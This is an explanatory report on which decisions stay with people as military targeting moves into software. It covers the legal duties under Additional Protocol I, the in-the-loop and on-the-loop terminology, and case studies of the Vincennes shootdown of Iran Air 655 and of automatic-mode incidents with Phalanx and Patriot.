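# Which Authority Stayed Human When Military Decisions Moved into Software: The Documented Cases

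## The steps of an attack and the offices that answer for it

Armed forces have used computers to help carry out attacks for decades. A warship's combat system tracks aircraft that no lookout could see, and some air-defence batteries can fire at incoming missiles without an order. More recently, programs have searched drone video for vehicles and proposed people and buildings to bomb. Throughout, the law of armed conflict and each country's own regulations have held people responsible for attacks. The documented cases run from 1988, when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, to February 2026, when a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. In each case, it is hard to establish which authority people actually kept, because an officer can hold the title of commander while a program, or a setting someone else chose months before, determines what a commander used to decide.

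### What has to happen before a weapon hits something

Military manuals divide an attack into steps in various ways. Nine decision functions (steps that a person or a program can perform) are enough to follow who does what. In an invented example, rockets keep landing on a brigade's bridge, and one of the brigade's drones is filming a farmyard at the edge of a small town, where a truck has just parked.

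| Function | The question in the farmyard | How a program could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is there anything in the picture? | An image classifier draws a box round the truck |
| Track | Is this the truck from ten minutes ago? | Software keeps one label on it while it drives behind trees |
| Identify | Is it a rocket launcher, or a lorry carrying pipes? | The classifier assigns a type and a confidence score |
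| Nominate | Does it belong on the list of proposed targets, and how high? | A ranking program places it above other candidates |
| Check legality and expected civilian harm | Is it a military objective, and who is in the farmhouse? | A model estimates how many people are nearby |
| Choose the weapon | Which gun, which shell, what moment? | A program pairs the truck with the nearest loaded howitzer |
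| Approve | Shall the brigade attack this truck? | A rule approves everything above a set score |
| Release | Fire | The gun fires by itself, or a munition dives by itself |
| Assess | What did the shell hit? | Software compares images from before and after |

Software can take over any step in the table while people keep the others. The brigade might buy only a detector, so that a sergeant who used to watch video now checks its detections and people still do everything from identification onward. It might keep the sergeant at his screen and buy a munition that steers itself onto the truck after its radio link fails. Or it might hand over every step except approval. The colonel in command then still decides on each truck, but only among trucks that a program found, identified and ranked, and with a program's estimate of the civilians at risk. She can refuse a bad proposal but cannot approve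 a strike on a launcher the program missed, and if the classifier mistook pipes for rocket tubes, even a careful decision may rest on that mistake.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or options but does not itself release a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study of what Denmark's forces might adopt, cites the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as evidence that AI has spread from single weapons into the planning and command of whole operations. If this is right, a question about firing one weapon covers only a small part of the table.

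The farmyard strike takes minutes. Many attacks begin much earlier, with target development, the staff work that turns information about a place or person into an approved entry on a target list. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) includes extracts from the May 2016 edition of the American manual on the subject. In the manual, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. It may be a facility, an individual, a virtual object, a piece of equipment or an organization. A front company that ships arms for a terrorist network can be a target, while the network itself is the adversary. Staff may validate an entry only if its function ties to the commander's objectives and an attack on it would meet the law of war. So a duty officer may approve a strike based on a check that an analyst made for an older list, and an outdated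 entry may look the same as a current one.

### Authorising, stopping and answering

The colonel can approve the strike because her orders let a brigade commander shell vehicles of this kind, up to a certain level of expected civilian harm. Above that level, she has to ask the division. Her power to approve the strike is called engagement authority, which is the power, given by orders or rules, to decide that forces may use weapons against a particular target.

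Armies tend to give more people the power to stop an attack than the power to authorise one. The drone operator cannot authorise any part of an attack, but he and the officer at the battery can each call off the guns if two children walk into the yard. How useful this power is depends on what its holder can see and how much time he has to act, and nobody can stop an unguided shell once it has been fired.

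The duty to answer for an attack afterwards belongs to an office, and it can fall on someone who neither authorised the attack nor had a chance to stop it. A division commander who was asleep at the time may still have to explain why his brigades worked from a map with no schools marked on it. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats it as a principle that authority always comes with responsibility, and NATO's definition of command and control, which Trabucco and Larsen quote, also joins the two. The principle is hard to dispute as a rule for organising an army, but it may not hold in a particular attack, because software can leave the whole duty to answer with an officer who had very little left to decide.

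### The loop, and what happens when nobody acts

Officials usually describe human involvement in an attack in terms of a loop. A human is *in* the loop when the system does not attack until a person acts, and *on* the loop when the system acts while a person watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026) takes similar definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch publication and argues that the Pentagon should stop using them.

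DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, has several objections to the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", and the most damaging is that the choice between them depends on where one draws the loop. He uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when something appears ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front, even though the driver does the same thing in both cases. He adds that the terms set no minimum for how much the human has to do, and that they draw attention away from people involved earlier in the process. His own examples support his argument. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that his side had no authority to have a human out of the loop. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could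 stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. The two men may not have disagreed, because neither remark makes clear which decision the loop covers.

The labels do preserve one useful distinction, which is what happens when nobody acts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the ranking program sends the colonel forty trucks an hour and she has time to examine ten. Under an approval rule, the brigade attacks only the trucks she approves, so it fires at ten at most. Under a veto rule, it attacks every truck she does not stop, so it fires at thirty she never looked at, plus any of the ten she lets through. If one nomination in ten is mistaken, about three of those thirty attacks are wrong. With *N* nominations, *k* of them examined and an error rate *e*, the expected number of wrong attacks that no person considered is zero under the approval rule and *e* × (*N* − *k*) under the veto rule.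 Under the veto rule, that number grows as the software gets faster, even if its error rate stays the same.

The colonel still commands the brigade and can still stop any single attack. But the decision to fire at the thirty trucks now belongs, if it belongs to anyone, to whoever set the qualifying score and whoever switched the default, and those may be other officers who acted on another day. An automatic mode builds this arrangement into a weapon, which fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. This may be the only way to defend a ship against a missile that arrives in seconds. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 regulates such settings for United States forces.

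An approval rule can also weaken even if no one repeals it. A colonel who approves forty trucks an hour as targets has ninety seconds for each one, and if she stops checking, the results come close to those of the veto rule. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

### The duties of those who plan or decide

The main treaty rules stand in Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text. Article 57, in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), places its central duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That covers the staff officer who builds the plan as well as the colonel who approves it. Both must:

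- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

When several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. A separate, looser clause of Article 57 calls for "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air.

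Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When in doubt about a school, a house or a place of worship, attackers must presume it has no military use. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people. Neither rule translates easily into a classifier's confidence score, because the treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

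Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who must do this, so the natural reading is that the duty applies to anyone who can stop the attack, including the drone operator. They also did not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. If only a program is watching the yard for the last two minutes, its camera can record the children without anyone learning that they are there.

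How much the law requires of an attacker depends partly on the meaning of "feasible". States declared their own interpretations when they joined the treaty. One declaration, in a collection kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, limits the word to what is feasible with the information and means available at the time. The ICRC concedes that the practical meaning remains controversial, and says it may depend partly on the importance and urgency of destroying the target. Queguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, defends the flexible wording, arguing that mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable but that the rules still set clear standards of conduct. Software that lets a brigade search a month of video in a minute makes more verification feasible, but the same speed gives commanders a reason to say that there was no time.

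Lawyers also disagree about whether a human must do any of this. Some argue that Article 57 requires an analysis, and that a machine would satisfy it by performing the analysis as well as an officer. Others reply that the article refers to people ("those who") and that a duty requires someone who can breach it. This reply seems to me to go too far if it means that officers may not delegate any of the checking, because they have always relied on instruments. It is stronger on proportionality. A program can forecast how many people a blast will kill, but deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and someone has to take responsibility for judging whether the deaths would be "excessive".

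Courts and military lawyers test that judgement by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information that the actual commander had, or could have obtained, at the time. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about how a system was trained and tested, and about its risks, to meet this standard. A colonel who doesn't know how often the classifier confuses pipes with rocket tubes will struggle to judge how much weight to give its score.

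One legal check, the weapons review, comes before there is any target. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A munition that picks its own target clearly needs this review. It is less clear whether software that only proposes targets needs one, and Trabucco and Larsen list this among the open legal questions.

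### Who answers when the launcher was a lorry

Suppose the colonel approved, the shell landed, and the truck was carrying pipes to a building site. Command responsibility is the liability of a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges states to make commanders prevent breaches and, where necessary, suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors do not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures against it when they knew of it or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, sets a similar test for military commanders. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, because they must have known of the crimes or consciously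 disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

All these rules depend on a breach or crime by a subordinate, and there may be none in the farmyard case. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates them. If the gunner and the colonel honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher, they meant to hit a launcher. The program cannot count as the guilty subordinate either, because the provisions concern forces and persons under a commander's control. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility is disputed. The colonel also could not claim the Statute's narrow defence of superior orders by pointing to the program's ranked list, because that defence covers orders from a government or a superior.

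Command responsibility has had a difficult history at the International Criminal Court, even with ordinary troops. ICC Forum recounts that the Court's first case on the doctrine concerned rape and pillage by Jean-Pierre Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him on 8 June 2018. National law also varies. Case Matrix Network, which writes guidelines for practitioners, counted at least 16 member states that had adopted all or many of the Rome Statute's requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 other states with various provisions for punishing commanders.

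The state is easier to hold responsible, at least in theory. Under Article 91, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of persons in its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty officer first, and the Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility untouched. But there must still be a violation. If the brigade did everything feasible to check the truck, it may have killed a driver by mistake without breaking any rule.

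### States outside the Protocol

About 175 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Libya, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and India are not parties either. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2016) points out that the United States took a full part in the negotiations.

Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, binds these states instead. According to the ICRC's casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, and the customary versions apply both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. In the ICRC's study of customary law, Rule 14 covers proportionality, Rule 16 the verification of targets, Rule 19 the duty to cancel, and Rules 152 and 153 command responsibility. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation,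 finds the duty to take precautions clearly established in Rule 15. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, lists Articles 57 and 58 alongside Rules 15 to 20 and 22 to 24.

The core duties apply to American, Israeli and Iranian forces whatever treaties their governments have signed. States dispute whether customary law requires a weapons review, and how far it includes the presumption, in cases of doubt, that schools and houses are not military targets. None of the three governments has joined the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court can try their nationals for crimes committed on the territory of a state that has.

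### The office, the name and the lawyer

A responsible office is the post that law or regulations make answerable for a decision. A named officeholder is a person publicly identified as holding that post at the time. Outsiders often know one without the other. An army may disclose that a brigade commander had to approve every strike but withhold who commanded the brigade that night, or a general's name may be public while the order that delegated his authority stays secret. The existence of a responsible office is not evidence that anyone punished, dismissed or reprimanded the officer who held it.

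Article 82 obliges states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. It does not require a lawyer to be present whenever a weapon is fired, and it gives lawyers no power to approve or forbid an attack. In most armed forces the commander may reject the advice and then answers for doing so, though national orders can give lawyers more authority. A statement that lawyers reviewed a strike therefore does not establish who authorised it or what information the lawyers reviewed. In the farmyard case, a lawyer who saw the words "rocket launcher" and an estimate of zero civilians could give sound advice on a false description.

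### Grades of evidence

Armed forces keep most of their orders, logs and targeting software secret, so the strength of a claim depends heavily on who makes it.

Official investigations rank highest as sources because investigators can question the crew and review the recordings. However, the armed force is often investigating itself and may publish only part of what it found. Official statements rank next because they are issued in an office's name. Admissions that hurt the speaker's own side deserve particular weight, but officials who say "a human makes every decision" seldom specify which of the nine functions they mean.

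Anonymous officials and soldiers may know far more than any spokesman will say, but readers cannot check their access or motives, and several articles that rely on the same two people count as one source. The reliability of press and UN reports depends on the evidence behind them. Wreckage, satellite images and video can show which weapon hit a place, but they rarely show who approved the strike or what a screen displayed beforehand.

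Manufacturers' claims are the weakest evidence of what happened, because the company has something to sell and is usually describing what a weapon can do. A brochure can be good evidence that a munition has a mode in which it selects its own target, but showing that a crew switched that mode on during a particular attack requires evidence from the attack itself.

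## Iran Air Flight 655: the ship's computer tracked, the captain fired

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed they had shot down an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran had bought before its revolution.

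The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it. Fogarty served on the staff of General George Crist, whose command ran American operations in the Gulf, so the command was in effect investigating itself. The investigators lacked the wreckage and the flight recorder, which Iran would have had to supply, but they had tapes on which Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded its radar data. Two censored Department of Defense copies of the report are in circulation, and the second shows several passages that are blank in the first, including much of the rules of engagement.

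### What Aegis did and what it left to people

Aegis connected a long-range radar, computers, the displays in the ship's combat information centre and the missile launchers. It detected and tracked aircraft automatically. The radar found an aircraft and measured its bearing, range, speed and altitude. The computers gave the aircraft a track number, followed it, and shared the track with other ships over the Link 11 data link. They also sent a coded query once a minute to the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder. Once someone had ordered an attack, Aegis calculated the intercept and guided the missiles.

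The ship's computer tracked the aircraft but did not identify its type, a point Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed when he endorsed the investigation report. The radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. People had to identify the aircraft by combining the track with the IFF reply, the radio, the airline timetable and the latest intelligence.

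A crew could also let Aegis fire in automatic mode under standing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. The second Department of Defense copy lists the rules in force that morning. One would have labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it flew between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, but the Airbus never reached 400. Censors blacked out the first entry on the list, but the firing sequence leaves little doubt that people launched the missiles. Captain William Rogers turned a key, and the missile system supervisor asked for confirmation of the order before pressing a button marked "firing authorize". The ship's one working Phalanx, a close-range gun that can fire automatically, was set to hold fire.

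An operator gave the airliner its first hostile label, "unknown assumed enemy", as it crossed the coast. He was following the task force's directives, which required ships to apply that label to every track originating in Iran.

### Seven minutes

The flight left at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. *Vincennes* detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. *The Fog of War*, the official history by the Naval History and Heritage Command, partly attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. At 06:49 the ship began warning the aircraft on the military distress frequency, although the task force had been briefed that airliners would not answer there. Warnings on the civilian distress frequency followed a minute later. They gave a course and speed but, as Fogarty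 found of such warnings generally, did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The cruiser could not easily listen to air traffic control because it had only one suitable radio, and retuning it could take an hour.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced an IFF code that intelligence reports associated with Iranian F-14s, and a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. In the same minute, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other into firing position, which threw books and loose equipment around the room. At 06:51 Rogers's air-defence adviser told the admiral in Bahrain that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

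The aircraft was 20 miles away at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected none of the radar emissions he expected from an attacker. Then a petty officer began calling out a falling altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The missiles launched about 17 seconds later and hit the aircraft 21 seconds after that.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people said then or recalled later |
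|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | "Possible F-14" over the internal circuits |
| 06:52 | 25 miles, 8,400 ft | One operator recalled 12,000 ft, followed by a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Another recalled 7,700 ft at 15 miles |
| 06:54, launch | 10 miles, 12,950 ft, 385 knots | Recollections ranged from 6,000 to 10,000 ft; one gave 445 knots |
| 06:54:43, impact | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Several recalled about 7,000 ft |

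The report's timeline counts seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact, while Crist counts seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. These figures cannot both be right, because 38 seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the impact. The discrepancy does not affect the altitudes.

### The fighter's code and the reassigned number

Civilian and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The tapes show the Airbus replying only with Mode III code 6760. The identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100 on a separate instrument, the remote control indicator, which an operator has to set to a particular distance and which does not follow an aircraft as it moves. He had set it on Bandar Abbas as the airliner left, and atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying signals unusually far,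 so the Department of Defense report treats a reply from another aircraft, perhaps a military one on the ground, as a plausible source. The supervisor also remembered a Mode III code of 6675, which was not the airliner's either and fits this explanation well.

This seems only partly a crew error. The operator should have moved the setting, but the instrument could show a reply without linking it to a track, which the main system always did. Nothing on the large screens indicated that the "F-14" label rested on a single reading that was never repeated.

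The track number caused a different confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474. The number soon changed to 4131, probably because another ship had given the same aircraft its own number and Link 11 kept only one of the two numbers. Fogarty's executive summary mentions only 4131. By 06:52 the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, and an operator on *Vincennes* called it up for five seconds.

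The false altitudes could therefore have come from somebody entering the old number and reading out the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The recorded data offer modest support for this, since Track 4474 was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the identification supervisor later remembered. But it was at 11,900 feet, and the system dropped it forty seconds after the operator looked, before the petty officer's main series of altitude reports. The old number might explain an isolated wrong reading, but not why the petty officer repeated the same mistake mile after mile.

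### A climb reported as a dive

The petty officer was the tactical information coordinator, and his console would have shown the altitude rising. Yet he used every gap on the circuit to warn his superiors that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Crist could find no logical explanation for the discrepancy. He relied on the opinion of a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who had reached Bahrain after the hearings closed. They thought the petty officer's error might be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a man certain that a fighter is attacking may reject data that contradict his belief. Three other crew members supported his account of a descent, though Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently.

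The stress explanation is plausible, but investigators reached it mostly by ruling out other explanations. Other people in the same room read the climb correctly. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 by the end of 06:52. Memory may also have distorted some of the later testimony. Several witnesses remembered 7,800 feet just before or at the launch, but Aegis showed no such altitude around then until the aircraft was falling, so they may have been remembering a reading from after the hit. Faulty memory cannot explain what the petty officer shouted before the hit.

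Poor display design explains why nobody corrected him. The four large screens in front of the commanders showed position, course and identity but no live altitude. To know whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read its altitude on a small console display and remember the previous reading. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens and finding better ways to separate vital data from the rest.

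Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, Rogers's air-defence adviser, had a computer readout in front of him. He testified that the data had meant little to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since the officers believed their colleagues over the computer's correct data.

The Navy had reasons to prefer a finding that Aegis had worked, and one of its own centres analysed the tapes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would also harm the Aegis programme. But witnesses aboard USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, also described a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, so the basic finding looks secure. The tapes had one serious gap because they could not show what Rogers, Lustig or the tactical action officer had called up on their own consoles. Nobody can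 therefore establish whether any of them looked at the altitude and misread it or never looked.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome. Crowe doubted that one more fact would have settled the matter with so little time left. Crist thought Lustig's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the Aegis data alone. I think the evidence favors Crist, because Rogers had already heard "F-14" and still held his fire at 20 miles. The differences at 10 miles were a closer aircraft and a report that it was diving at him.

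### Who could fire, and who could have stopped him

Rogers did not need permission to fire. The rules of engagement, as printed in the second Department of Defense copy, made defending his ship his primary responsibility and let a commander on the scene declare a force hostile when he had no time to consult superiors. They required positive identification before an attack, except against an aircraft that had shown hostile intent or committed a hostile act. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, revised rules emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at.

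He reported to his superior anyway. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, agreed to the attack on condition that *Vincennes* warn the aircraft first. His approval was a weak check because Link 11 was not working on his command ship, his staff kept the airline schedules in another office, and they had no time to verify what *Vincennes* told them. The request he received was to fire on an F-14, so it already included the misidentification.

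The cruiser's standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons. Lustig could recommend firing but not order it. Rogers had rearranged the watch so that Lustig, his best air-defence officer, sat next to him, managing the air picture while also reporting on both battles to Bahrain by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, took over as anti-air warfare coordinator, and Crist concluded that this had removed a second check on the reports. Rogers practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless the captain objects. He was watching the gunboats and did not usually read his own console. He kept his full engagement authority and exercised it himself, but he based his decision on a summary.

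Commander David Carlson of *Sides* correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, but he had no power to stop the attack. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and based his judgment on its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew had recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight, but the officer they say they told did not recall hearing this. *Sides* had come under the tactical command of *Vincennes* two minutes earlier. Carlson's assessment concerned the danger to *Sides*, which the aircraft was going to pass, and he then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

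Crowe wrote that the F-14 label hardly mattered, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, a good part of the decision belonged to whoever wrote the order about tracks from Iran, an implication Crowe may not have intended. The Department of Defense report lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, some of them legs of one journey, while the second copy shows about one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week. Crist directed a correction to the order.

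### The captain and the gunboats

Carlson's best-known criticism concerns events before the airliner took off. In a 1989 letter to *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, he portrayed *Vincennes* as too eager for action and Iranian forces as unthreatening in the month before the shootdown.

Some of the recorded facts support him. *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, a finding that is blank in the first Department of Defense copy of the report but appears in the second. The rules allowed such pursuit only while the attackers still posed an imminent threat. According to the report, the cruiser sounded general quarters and headed north at 06:13, two minutes before its helicopter reported that the boats had fired on it. The timing also supports him, though it may be only a logging error.

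Other evidence favours Rogers. He testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him, and the captain of USS *Montgomery*, the frigate beside him, also said that two of them appeared to close. Before Less approved the gunfire, his headquarters asked whether the boats were leaving, and *Vincennes* replied that they were closing. Rogers also let the airliner pass the 20-mile mark after Less had agreed and Lustig had asked to fire, which a captain looking for an excuse to shoot would hardly have done. The evidence of recklessness is therefore much stronger for the pursuit of the boats than for the missile launch. But the two are hard to separate completely, because the gun battle kept Rogers from looking at the air picture.

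### Who answered

The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe explained the disaster on television, as American diplomat John Buche recalled in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later reported that Crowe had described the aircraft as diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor at 383 knots, about 440 miles an hour.

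Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that Less had been right to agree, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. When the Pentagon published the findings, it conceded that "mistakes were made", as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported.

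Only one officer came close to a formal reproach. On 5 August Crist announced a non-punitive letter of censure for Rogers's air-defence adviser, for failing to make sure that what he told his captain was accurate. The released report withholds the adviser's name, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Lustig. Crowe recommended against the letter because he thought Lustig's performance was not culpable and that a letter meant as private advice could not serve that purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn on 19 August. President Reagan agreed with Carlucci's actions the same day in a statement that attributed the accident to the war between Iran and Iraq (Reagan Library, 1988).

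Press reports in 1990 disclosed that the Navy had since awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's commander and Lustig a commendation medal.

Iran held the American state responsible rather than any officer. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran maintained that the United States had recklessly shot down the aircraft in violation of international law. Iran brought a case before the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the judges could rule on whether the attack had been lawful. The United States paid a sum usually given as $61.8 million for the victims' families, *ex gratia*, without admitting legal liability.

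## Patriot and Phalanx: air defences with an automatic firing mode

The Phalanx gun that *Vincennes* kept on hold in 1988 can carry out nearly a whole attack by itself. Its radar searches for and tracks incoming missiles, its computer calculates from their movement whether they threaten the ship, and the gun fires at those that do if the crew has enabled automatic fire. The Phalanx of the 1980s fired 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile flying at 600 knots covers a mile in five or six seconds.

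A captain cannot study a target in that time, so he has to decide beforehand. When he enables the gun, he lets it fire at anything that moves like an incoming missile until someone changes the setting. He still exercises his engagement authority, but over a category of objects rather than a target he has seen. Whether he uses it well depends on what else might come near his ship in that period.

### When to enable the gun

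A crew also makes a decision when it leaves automatic firing off. Captain Glenn Brindel had his Phalanx in manual mode during the 1987 attack on USS *Stark*, in which two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he told reporters that his crew was switching the gun to automatic but had only seconds to react. In the timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun in "standby mode" about a minute before the first hit.

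The Phalanx may also have malfunctioned. Anonymous sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that investigators suspected a fault because the system should have given a warning even in manual mode. But the same sources stressed that there was no evidence the gun could not have fired if the crew had had time to select automatic. If they and Brindel were right, a fault may have prevented the warning, but the manual setting kept the gun from firing.

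On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode hit a friendly ship. The battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling the coast with the frigate USS *Jarrett* nearby. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the incident began with smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The British destroyer HMS *Exeter* warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. *Missouri* launched chaff, material that confuses a missile's radar, and the chaff fell between the two American ships. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already set to engage automatically, locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds struck *Missouri*.

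The Fandom wiki article *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries. It places the burst before dawn, during a real attack by a Silkworm anti-ship missile. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, decoys confused that missile and HMS *Gloucester* shot it down. No published inquiry seems to settle which alarm it was. Both accounts of the Phalanx burst are secondary, though they agree on the setting and the chaff. Someone had earlier chosen to let the gun fire without human approval, and nobody aboard *Jarrett* chose to shoot at a cloud of chaff with a battleship behind it. The danger of that earlier choice depended on where *Missouri* would be later and what she would launch.

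The accident of 4 June 1996 led to an official inquiry. During RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was supposed to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6E Intruder. Its Phalanx shot down the Intruder instead. Both aviators ejected, and *Yugiri* picked them up. *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), an Associated Press story in The Virginian-Pilot, quoted a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might be to blame. The two countries stopped using live ammunition while they investigated. In October, Japan's Defense Agency attributed the accident to errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Japan's naval chief also ruled out mechanical failure, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*.

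"Human error" is a fair verdict, but it also means the gun worked as designed. A tow plane and its target fly the same course at nearly the same speed, so a computer that judges by movement has little basis for telling them apart. The main safeguard was the crew's choice of when to let the gun fire. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise was also testing how fast the crew could respond. That can't have encouraged them to double-check the target. Phalanx later received cameras aligned with the barrel, which let an operator see what the gun is pointing at.

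The current American version of Phalanx, Block 1B, can operate manually and automatically at the same time. The specialist blog Naval Gazing describes an operator firing at boats under manual control, in bursts of 50 rounds, while the search radar keeps looking for missiles to shoot down automatically. A captain's statement that a sailor controls the gun may therefore be true only for boats.

### Patriot's two settings

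Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, reaches much farther than Phalanx. Identifying hostile targets is also harder with Patriot, because friendly aircraft fly through its airspace all day. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. A higher-level command post, the battalion's Information and Coordination Central, links several batteries.

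Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto one. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. This description blurs the difference between the modes, because an operator who can only override is on the loop rather than in it.

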